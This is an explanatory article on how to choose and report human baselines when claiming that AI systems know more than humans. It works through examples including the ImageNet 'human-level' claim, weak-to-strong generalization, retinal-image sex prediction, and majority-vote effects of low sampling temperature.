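# Choosing the human baseline for claims that AI knows more than humans

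## What "exceeding humans" can mean

A human baseline is the human performance, or the body of human knowledge, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is compared with. Claims that a system is "human-level" or "superhuman" always depend on a baseline, often an unstated one. These terms may mean that the system does better than the people who labelled its training data, the best expert anyone could find, or everything humanity has written down. A test result can support one of these claims and be irrelevant to another.

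Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2025), for example, trained language models to label sentences from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign speeches as neutral, anti-elitist or people-centric in *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*. Four Yale undergraduates, coached by the project's specialist in populism, labelled about 15,000 sentences. The specialist then labelled the 14 test speeches from scratch, and the researchers scored both the students and the models against those labels using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, this measure balances the share of sentences given the label that deserved it against the share of deserving sentences that received it, then averages the results across labels. The students scored 0.737, while RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the students' labels, scored 0.800.

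The model beat the four students who taught it, as a group. They had divided the speeches among themselves, and the study gives only their joint score, so we can't tell whether the best of them would have beaten the model. The model lost to the specialist only because the specialist's labels counted as the correct answers, so no one could do better than tie. The score gives no evidence that the model knew anything humanity didn't. A person had already written down every correct answer, the definition of populism came from the political science literature, and the model could only apply three ready-made labels.

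In the same study, Chalkidis and colleagues ran the model over 713 speeches from 2015 to 2025 and computed an index of populist intensity for each. The average rose from 1.67 in the 2016 primaries to 6.30 in the general election campaign, then fell to 2.44 in 2020 and 1.50 in 2024. That pattern may well be new, but the researchers found it, using the model as an instrument. They would need to defend it with evidence about the speeches, regardless of how much the model outperformed the students.

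### Three baselines

The labellers are the people whose answers, ratings or demonstrations went into training the model. Comparing a model with them answers a practical question: is it a better annotator than the people it might replace? Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use a formal version of this comparison. Write R(f_i) for the average score of human source i on some set of test questions, and R(h) for the model's average on the same questions. The model "transcends" its sources when

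R(h) > max_i R(f_i),

that is, when it beats the best single source. Because both sides are averages over the whole test, a model can meet this condition and still lose to a tax lawyer on tax law.

Many published "human" scores set an even lower bar. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines the source of the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which models soon overtook people. For one reading-comprehension task, the human score was the majority vote of four native speakers on 166 items. For a task about word meanings, the annotators were not lexicographers and had no list of senses. A model that beats such a score has outperformed a handful of people, who may not be the ones who labelled its training data.

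The best available expert is the strongest specialist or team that an evaluator can find for the questions, under stated time and resources. This baseline tests whether the model is the better adviser, and the result depends heavily on which experts take part. In *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018*, Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2025) describe a contest in which nine specialists in French flora and 19 automated systems identified 75 plants from photographs. The botanists could consult any reference book. The best system identified 84% of the plants correctly, more than five of the nine botanists did, while the top botanist identified 96.7%. Had the organisers recruited only those five botanists, they could truthfully have announced that a machine had beaten the experts. The systems date from 2018, so the gap between the best system and the top botanist should not be taken as current.

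The same problem arises in medicine, with finer gradations of expertise. In *Saliency-based 3D convolutional neural network for categorising common focal liver lesions*, a model classified 79.6% of 113 liver lesions correctly from scans. Radiology residents averaged 68%, general radiologists 74% and academic radiologists 86%. Only the model's lead over the residents was statistically significant. With so few lesions, its differences from the other two groups could be chance, so the scores don't establish that it ranks between them.

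Some researchers deliberately study models whose ability falls between that of two groups of people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts and less capable than a group of experts on the same task. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge whether they succeeded. The design requires "better than humans" to be true of the model for one group and false for the other.

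The recorded literature is everything humans have written down and kept accessible, whether or not anyone now remembers it. Comparing a model with this literature tests whether the model can make discoveries. One correct result that nobody had recorded would be enough to show that it can, even if the model does badly on average. Scores on a test with a known answer key can't show this, because people already have the answers. Evaluators therefore have to search old publications instead of marking answers.

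### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. The model predicts a withheld word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. A model that has stored the name of Peru's capital can more easily predict that word when it is missing from a sentence, and over billions of sentences the model stores a great deal of what people have written. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way learns to imitate a group of people, with their separate skills and biases, rather than any one person.

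Labels and ratings usually come afterwards. People write sample answers, sort examples into categories as the Yale students did, or choose the better of two responses, and further training adjusts the model towards what they supplied. This stage can teach the model new facts, and it can also teach it to pick out what a user is asking for from what it has already learned.

Recorded outcomes are a different kind of source because the answer comes from what later happened, such as whether a patient's brain bled after a stroke, regardless of what doctors expected. *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation* compares a model with a group of specialists at predicting this bleeding from scans. It measures performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient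 who bled than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.842, while the specialists averaged 0.677 and the best of them scored 0.751.

Finally, a model can practise on tasks whose results are checked automatically. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only feedback, and became stronger than any human player. Language models practise in a similar way on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on programs that a computer can run. Unlike text and labels, which pass on what people already believed, outcomes and automatic checks can provide information that no person had. They therefore give a model a more direct way to learn things that are not in the recorded literature, although it may just as easily use them to relearn what every textbook contains.

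The labellers are only one of a model's human sources, and often a small one. The populism study allows a rough estimate of how much they contributed. RoBERTa scored 0.746 against the students' labels. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, trained on the same labels but without pretraining, scored 0.630. The two programs also differ in design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two large commercial models that were pretrained but given only a definition and a task description instead of the students' labels, scored lower still, at 0.503 and 0.574. RoBERTa's score depended on the students' labels and very probably also on the text of the huge number of unnamed writers used in its pretraining, so comparing the model only with the students leaves out those writers.

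### What somebody knows and what a group could work out

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has exact terms for the difference between a person's knowledge and a group's. In the standard account, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, a person knows p if p is true in every possible situation that the person's information does not rule out. It follows that whatever a person knows is true, so a confident wrong answer is never knowledge. It also follows that a person who knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q.

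Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, extend this to groups. Write K_i p for "person i knows p". For a group G:

- Somebody in G knows p, written S_G p, when K_i p holds for at least one member i.
- G has distributed knowledge of p, written D_G p, when a person who knew everything that each member knows would know p.

If somebody knows p, the group has distributed knowledge of it. The reverse fails, and two people are enough to show why. Suppose Ana, a botanist, knows that a certain shrub grows on a hillside (p). Ben, a geologist who has never been there, knows that if the shrub grows on that hillside, the soil contains nickel (p implies q). There are four possible situations:

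| Situation | Can Ana rule it out? | Can Ben rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Shrub, nickel | No | No |
| Shrub, no nickel | No | Yes |
| No shrub, nickel | Yes | No |
| No shrub, no nickel | Yes | No |

Ana's information leaves two possible situations, and the soil contains nickel in only one of them, so she does not know q. Ben's information leaves three, one of which has no nickel, so he does not know q either. Their combined information leaves only the situation with the shrub and the nickel. The pair therefore has distributed knowledge of q, even though neither of them knows q individually.

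Suppose a mining company learns from a language model trained on Ana's field notes and Ben's articles that the hillside contains nickel. The model has outdone both of them on this question using only what they had written. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step in which a fact that was only distributed through a group becomes known to some member. Whether this step also adds to what humanity knows depends on whether facts that the literature only implies already count as known, which is harder to settle than the logic suggests.

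Distributed knowledge is a useful name for what a group could work out, but one reason not to take it literally as the baseline for all of humanity is that the logic is idealised. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, describes distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member of the group knows. In the chapter's formal model, people are also logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they know. In mathematics, anyone who knew the axioms would then already know every theorem that follows from them, proved or not, so no new proof could count as a discovery.

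Distributed knowledge also has no settled definition. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call it hypothetical knowledge, since the members need never talk, and compare 12 ways of making it precise. The most common way, used in the table, is to strike out every situation that any member can rule out. A rival approach is to take only what members can state as sentences in the logic's own language, and work out what follows from all those sentences together. The two can give different results when people hold information that this language cannot express. Similarly, an experienced botanist may recognise a plant by a look that no identification guide describes.

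These terms therefore match the three baselines only loosely. The best available expert stands in for "somebody knows", because an evaluator cannot question everyone alive and must look for the person most likely to have the answer. Experts who are allowed to confer come closer to distributed knowledge. The recorded literature overlaps with both, but it also includes facts that no living person knows, such as a measurement in a journal that nobody has opened for decades, and it leaves out what experts know but have never written down.

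### More facts, better answers, new findings

"Knows more" can also mean covering more subjects, being more accurate, or discovering something new, and the plant contest shows the difference. The competing systems had learned from pictures of 10,000 species, far more than the contest's 75 plants could test. This breadth sometimes helped. For two cultivated plants outside the top botanist's main field, the botanist proposed no species, while the best system ranked the correct one third. The botanist was still well ahead on accuracy. Neither breadth nor accuracy gave the system a way to discover a new species, because it could only choose from a fixed list of known ones. It would have given a plant unknown to science the name of a species on that list.

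Evaluators measure each of these achievements differently. Breadth is the number of subjects on which a model can give a useful answer, and accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that it gets right. Evaluators have to establish novelty one finding at a time. A model with a low score may still have knowledge that a plain question fails to draw out, which is one of the problems sandwiching experiments try to address.

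The stroke model is a harder case. It predicted bleeding better than the specialists did, and there are at least two possible explanations. It may have picked up a sign in the scans that no neurologist has described, or it may have weighed familiar signs more consistently than tired people do. If the first is true, the model contains something that medicine does not yet have. Testing this would require identifying the sign and then checking whether anybody has already published it.

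## Comparing the model with its labellers

Labellers are the easiest human baseline to find, because somebody kept their answers, but published comparisons often leave out who they were and how they worked. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that existing methods lack the rigour and documentation to measure differences between people and models reliably. A sound comparison takes four steps:

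1. Find out who supplied the labels, how many people there were, what training they had and what they could see when they answered.
2. Work out whether each label is a judgement or a recorded fact.
3. Choose the human score to beat before looking at the results. It can be the average labeller's score, the best labeller's score, or the score from taking the best answer that any labeller gave on each item.
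4. Score the people and the model on the same items, by the same rules.

What it means for a model to beat humans depends on whether its labels are human judgements or recorded facts. When the Yale students marked a sentence from a Trump speech as anti-elitist, they made a judgement, and a model trained on their labels could inherit their mistakes. That model can be compared with its labellers. The stroke model's labels record whether a patient's brain bled, and whoever entered that outcome was not trying to predict it. The model therefore has no labellers to beat in any useful sense, and an evaluator who wants a human baseline has to recruit people to attempt the task.

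Judgements also need an answer key from someone other than the labellers, as in the populism study, where the specialist supplied it.

### The human score behind the 2015 ImageNet claim

A well-known claim that AI surpassed people concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. Researchers trained their systems on about 1.2 million of the images and tested them on 100,000 others. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) combined six neural networks into a system with a top-5 error of 4.94%, the share of test images for which none of its five guesses was correct. The reported human error was 5.1%, and they called their result the first published instance of surpassing humans on this challenge. They added that it did not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general, because the system still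 made mistakes on images that people find easy.

The 5.1% was one person's score. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) tested two people, A1 and A2, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. For each image, both picked five categories from a list of all 1,000, with 13 example pictures beside each name. A1 practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% of them wrong. A2 practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Andrej Karpathy, who built the labelling interface, gave 5.1% on its web page as the error of "our best annotators", and He and colleagues later called that figure "human-level performance".

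Was the system's margin larger than sampling error? For an error rate p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

- For A1: √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) = 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points.
- For the system: √(0.0494 × 0.9506 / 100,000) = 0.0007, or 0.07 points.
- For the difference between them: √(0.57² + 0.07²) = 0.57 points.

The system's error rate was 0.16 points lower than A1's (4.94% against 5.1%), a little over a quarter of one standard error. If the two had the same true error rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly four times in five. A1's score on 1,500 images is consistent with a true error rate from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and the system's lead amounts to about two images in a sample of that size. To narrow the uncertainty in A1's score to 0.16 points either way, A1 would have had to label about 73,000 images, which would take about thirty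 40-hour weeks at the recorded pace of one minute per image.

This calculation covers only the uncertainty from the random choice of images A1 labelled. It leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of A1 as the annotator. Two people are too few to show how much trained annotators differ, and these two had practised for different lengths of time. A2's errors give some idea of what practice changes, since almost half came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. A1 made the same kind of mistake on about 18 images. Without those mistakes, A1's error rate would have been about 3.9%, clearly below the system's.

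A1 and the 2015 system were also scored on different sets of images, 1,500 for A1 and all 100,000 for the system. Russakovsky and colleagues had made a better comparison by scoring GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, on the same 1,500 images as A1. GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong. Their significance test treated the two scores as separate samples and gave a one-sided p-value of 0.022. A more sensitive test would use only the 118 images that one got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which is better. The published error rates imply that A1 alone was right on about 72 of these and GoogLeNet alone on about 46. If the two were equally good, a split this lopsided in A1's favour would occur only about 1% of the time. The evidence that A1 beat GoogLeNet was therefore much stronger than the evidence that the 2015 system beat A1.

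Neither A1 nor A2 was one of ImageNet's original labellers, so even a clear win over A1 would not have been a win over the labellers. ImageNet's builders collected pictures by searching for each category's name, then asked crowd workers to confirm that the pictures fitted. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a picture contains several objects, its label typically reflects the search query that found it and often does not name the most prominent object. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to label images again, and for nearly 40% of the images another label was at least as popular as the official one.

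Dog breeds are an exception that helps explain the result. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that these labels come from descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, often written by the dog's owner. Owners usually know the breed, so their labels are closer to recorded facts than to guesses from the picture. Fine distinctions between dogs, birds, snakes and the like accounted for 37% of A1's errors. A system that did better on dogs had learned from what many owners wrote down, whereas A1 had 13 example pictures per breed.

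Shankar and colleagues also repeated the comparison more carefully. Five of the researchers trained for the task, wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart, and labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. Half the images came from ImageNet's validation set, a separate set of 50,000 images with published labels, and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection gathered by nearly the same procedure. Each person and each system gave one answer per image, which counted as correct if it matched any category that reviewers had judged correct. On the validation images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, which was 3 to 9 points better than the systems of early 2015, so by this measure the 2015 claim was wrong. The best system of 2020 scored 95.5%, which beat two of the five people but was below the best person's score by a statistically significant margin.

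In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues inspected the mistakes made by A1 and GoogLeNet and judged about 0.3% of the 1,500 labels wrong. Estimates for the validation set are higher. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that at least 6% of its labels were wrong, and Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch, put the figure at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. These figures can't be converted directly into a corrected score for the 2015 system, which was scored on the test images instead. But a margin of 0.16 points was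 far smaller than the likely uncertainty in the labels, even before counting sampling error.

### Average, best and item-by-item scores

A1 and A2 both labelled 204 of the images, and Russakovsky and colleagues give enough detail to work out every human score on them:

| Whose answers | Errors out of 204 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 24 | 11.8% |
| Average of A1 and A2 | 17.5 | 8.6% |
| A1, the better annotator | 11 | 5.4% |
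| GoogLeNet | 10 | 4.9% |
| Either A1 or A2 correct | 5 | 2.4% |

On this smaller sample, GoogLeNet easily beats the average annotator and beats the better one, A1, by a single image. But it makes twice as many errors as the two people would if an image counted as correct whenever either of them labelled it correctly. A report could accurately lead with any of these three comparisons. A1's result also shows the risk of relying on a small sample, since A1 beat GoogLeNet on the full 1,500 images.

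The labellers' average score is a suitable baseline for a manager deciding whether to replace labellers drawn more or less at random from a pool. But careless labellers lower the average, so it is a poor measure of what people can do. The best labeller's score measures this better, provided that person answered enough items for the score to be reliable.

The item-by-item score measures how often at least one person in the group gave the right answer. It is the nearest practical equivalent of "somebody knows" in epistemic logic, except that it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. It is not the score of any actual person, and a benchmark published in 2025 shows how easily a reader could miss this.

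The *SEER* benchmark (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tests whether language models can find the exact words in a passage that express emotion. Two trained student workers made the answer key by marking the correct words together. The researchers then hired people through the recruitment site Prolific to do the same task, splitting 200 single sentences into surveys of 20 and assigning three people to each survey. They scored everyone with F1, which here measures the overlap between a person's marked words and the key, from 0 to 1.

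The results give two human scores, "Average" at 0.458 and "Best" at 0.672. The strongest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.673. The researchers computed "Best" by taking, for each sentence, the score of whichever of its three annotators came closest to the key. Each survey had three new annotators, so "Best" can combine scores from as many as 30 people, and nobody in the study is known to have scored 0.672 overall. The near tie therefore doesn't show that the model matched the best individual annotator.

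Simple arithmetic shows how far such a row can drift from any person's ability. If k people each answer an item correctly with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An item-by-item score counts an item as correct if at least one person answers it correctly. Three people who are each independently right half the time would score 87.5% together. Ten people guessing blindly on a test with four options per question would score 94%, though each of them expects to score 25%. Adding people never lowers the score, so an item-by-item score means little without the number of people.

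SEER's comparison has a second mismatch, which favours the model. Qwen3-32B scored 0.673 when it only had to list the emotional words, whereas people highlighted them within the passage. When the model had to reproduce the passage with those words marked, its best score was 0.579. That format is slightly unfair to the model, because a copying error earns it zero and people can't make one by highlighting. The safest reading is that the model beat the average hired annotator in both formats. SEER reports each model's mean score over five runs. A fair comparison with the "Best" row would instead take the model's best answer to each sentence from three of those runs, to match how the table scores people.

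Choosing one real person as the best labeller avoids the composite, but choosing them after scoring introduces a subtler error. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck in the questions. The top scorer in a large group is likely to have had some luck, so their score probably overstates their ability.

Suppose ten labellers each have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 4 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 80 + 1.54 × 4 = 86%. A model with a true accuracy of 84% is better than all ten labellers but would still usually score below the top scorer. In the condition for transcendence that Abreu and colleagues use, R(h) > max_i R(f_i), the right-hand side refers to true averages. Using observed scores instead makes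 the threshold too high, and the error grows with more labellers and fewer questions.

The remedy is to choose the best labeller on one set of items and compare that person with the model on another. The ImageNet experiment by Shankar and colleagues allows a rough version of this. Labeller E scored highest on the validation images, with 97.3%. On the ImageNetV2 images, E scored 96.5% and labeller C scored highest, with 96.7%. Choosing E on the first set and using only the second would therefore give a human score of 96.5% instead of 96.7%. The best system scored 89.6%, so the choice hardly matters here. A company that tests 40 versions of a model and reports the highest score inflates the model's result in the same way.

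To assess a claim about knowledge, it helps to count the items that the model got right and no labeller did. Of the 2,000 images, all five people missed ten, nine of them dogs and the other a monkey. For eight of those ten, at least one of the 72 systems was right. Every system missed 27 images, and for 25 of those, at least one person was right. The eight images that only systems got right are the best evidence in the experiment that systems could recognise something these people couldn't. But people had already supplied the correct answers, and the researchers had consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience on the hardest cases.

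### Students that beat weak teachers

A model trained on somebody's labels can be more accurate than that person. One reason is that errors can cancel out when labellers vote or when a model learns from many of them. Another is that the model had already learned something relevant before it was trained on the labels. Researchers can study this second possibility with an experimental design called weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels instead of a person.

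Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, it has three steps:

1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
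2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large pretrained model on those labels. This student's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The result is a fraction called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

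If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher's accuracy, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct labels. PGR becomes erratic when the teacher and ceiling are close together. With a teacher at 79% and a ceiling at 80%, one extra point of accuracy for the student takes PGR from 0 to 1.

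Burns and colleagues trained a student model at the level of GPT-4 only on labels from a teacher model at the level of GPT-2. The student recovered a substantial part of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels, even though the training rewarded it for agreeing with the teacher. Results improved on most of their 22 language tasks when they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagrees.

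Their result is less surprising if fine-tuning mainly shows the student which task to do. A fluent French speaker who is given a vocabulary test filled in by a beginner, with a third of the answers wrong, can still see that the task is translation and do it better than the beginner. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis that a large pretrained model likewise may not need to acquire new capabilities through fine-tuning. If so, a student that beats its teacher is using what it learned from millions of other people's writing during pretraining.

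Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by varying the amount of pretraining. They took 154 copies of one language model, Pythia-6.9B, and 317 of another, OLMo-7B, each saved at a different point in pretraining. They trained every copy on labels from a much smaller model, which judged which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of the Pythia series, did not beat the smaller model. Later ones did, and the gains then levelled off. The copies in each series differed only in how much pretraining they had received, so pretraining probably explains the improvement. The experiment covers only these preference judgements, and the results might differ for mathematics or programming.

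Pretraining is probably not the only way a student can outperform a weak teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a mathematical setting, linear regression, in which student and teacher are the same kind of model and the student has no structural advantage. The student sees too few of the teacher's labels to copy the teacher exactly, mistakes included. So a student that beats a weak teacher may be drawing on pretraining, but the result does not prove it.

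Other successors study how well a student can learn from a poor teacher. *Co-Supervised Learning* reports that PGR falls steadily as the student's ceiling rises further above its teacher, which suggests that this method will be less effective for supervising far more capable models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's accuracy that depend on the teacher's, and warns that training too long on weak labels leads the student to fit the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore trains a separate network to estimate which labels are reliable, and gives the student only those.

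Weak-to-strong experiments always have a correct answer key, which researchers need to measure the teacher, the student and the ceiling. Even a PGR of 1 therefore doesn't show knowledge beyond what people already had. When a model outperforms its human labellers, researchers should train a second model on the same labels, with much less pretraining or none. If the advantage disappears, most of it probably came from pretraining text. The word-counting classifier in the populism study served roughly this purpose and scored well below RoBERTa.

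### Labels that no doctor supplied

Sometimes neither the labellers nor the pretraining text could have supplied the answer. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They paired each photograph with facts from the patient's records, including age and sex. No doctor had judged from a retina whether the patient was a man or a woman, and eye specialists did not think they could.

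Given one eye photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network identified which was which 97% of the time. It estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years. Doctors guessing sex from the photographs would have been right about half the time, so their guesses would have been little better than noise as training labels. The network was trained instead on patient records, which gave the correct sex for nearly every patient, so it could learn a relation between eyes and sex that no doctor had taught it.

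The people who recorded each patient's sex had met the patient or asked, so they would have been more accurate than any network. Comparing the network with them is therefore almost meaningless. The fair comparison is with people who see only the retinal photograph, and Poplin and colleagues did not make that comparison for sex.

Their result also left open whether the network had detected anatomy or some accident of how clinics took the photographs. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a new model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the loss came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small central pit that gives the sharpest vision. On healthy eyes accuracy was 85.4%,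 which makes an accident of photography less likely and suggests that the fovea contains some of the information the model used.

In *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021) used a network that judges small patches of the image separately and averages the results. It did about as well as a more complex network, so the information had to be present in local details. Most of it came from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and from the macula, the area around the fovea. The researchers could not tell how these regions differed between men and women.

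In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Özturan and colleagues (2023) turned the locations a network relied on into a description that people could use. They trained their own network to recognise sex, studied images highlighting the regions that influenced it, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes might differ. Nine of the guesses held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up on another set. In the photographs of male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Four of the five findings concern blood vessels, so those four may all measure one underlying difference.

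The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, they had done no better than chance, or than a group of people with no medical training. Afterwards they did significantly better. The network may also rely on other signs, since highlighted regions can suggest an explanation but not prove it. But tests on the photographs themselves supported the five differences, and that evidence doesn't depend on whether the network uses them.

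## How a model can outscore every labeller without adding knowledge

The retinal network learned from patients' records. When a model instead learns only from people's answers and still outscores every one of them, the knowledge was usually already spread among those people, and the model made better use of it than any of them could alone.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed R(h) > max_i R(f_i) as the condition for transcendence, which Abreu and colleagues later adopted. *Transcendence* allows a source to give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so f_i(y|x) is the probability that source i gives answer y to question x. R(f_i) is the source's expected reward, meaning its average score over both the test questions and the answers it might give.

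A model can outscore every labeller whether or not anyone already knew the answers. It can do this by denoising, where its sources' independent errors cancel out; by selection, where it follows the source that knows the subject on each question; or by composition, where it combines facts from different sources into an answer that none of them had.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose 11 labellers answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake gives no clue about whether the next person will make it too. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has probability

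Σ C(11, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(11 − j) = 0.92, summing from j = 6 to j = 11.

A model that learned to give the majority's answer would score about 92%, 22 points more than any labeller. Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If votes are independent and every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

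The gain depends on the labellers making independent errors. If all 11 learned from the same faulty textbook and gave the same wrong answers to the same 30% of questions, their vote would score 70%, the same as each labeller alone. Real groups probably fall in between. The middle column below assumes that each labeller has an 85% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the questions and a 10% chance on the other 20%, which contain a trap. Each labeller's average score is again 70% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70).

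| Number of labellers voting | Independent errors | One question in five is a trap | Everyone makes the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

In the middle column, voting removes nearly all the errors on ordinary questions but makes the group almost certain to get the trap questions wrong. Adding labellers cannot raise the score above 80%.

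People can share errors without talking to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. These common causes tend to make people right or wrong together.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to recover a correct answer that most of a group rejects. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, according to an interview with McCoy reported by RetailWire, so a simple vote would have given the wrong answer. If each student had an independent one-in-three chance of being right, a majority vote of 11 students would be right only 12% of the time,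 and a vote of 101 almost never. The researchers therefore also asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose whichever answer was more popular than the group had predicted. MIT News reported that this method made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

Systematic errors, like random ones, can cancel out when labellers have different biases. Zhang and colleagues simulated five experts who sorted points into ten classes, each using their own fixed, distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their combined labels could beat the best of the five when the experts differed enough from one another and the model consistently chose its most likely answer.

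### Why a low temperature works like a vote

A model that imitates many people doesn't automatically take a vote among them. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a program then draws one answer at random. Suppose each of k sources is equally likely to have answered any given question in the training data. After perfect training, the model's probabilities are simply the average of theirs:

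f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

Since expected reward is itself an average over answers, the model's expected reward is the average of its sources' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

So a model that gives each answer as often as the labellers do can't outscore the best of them. With the 11 labellers, it would score 70%, the same as asking one of them at random.

Lowering a setting called temperature, written τ, turns imitation into voting. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5 they become 46%, 36% and 18%, and at 0.1 they become 79%, 21% and less than 1%. Close to zero, the model almost always gives the first answer, which is the one its sources gave most often, even if most of them gave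 other answers.

For example, two chess players might each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time. When they miss it, one always makes a particular blunder and the other always makes a different one. A model that averages their play gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move as often as either player does. At a temperature near zero, it plays the right move every time, although both players usually get the position wrong.

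A model can outscore its labeller even when it learns from only one person. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a person knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random, a model that imitates them perfectly will score higher than they do at a low enough temperature. This is because the model gives the person's usual answer instead of the occasional random one.

### A chess model trained on weak players

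Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the chess website Lichess, using a database of about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained three small language models to predict the text of these games. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of moves and a result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

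To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which they had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best players in its training data.

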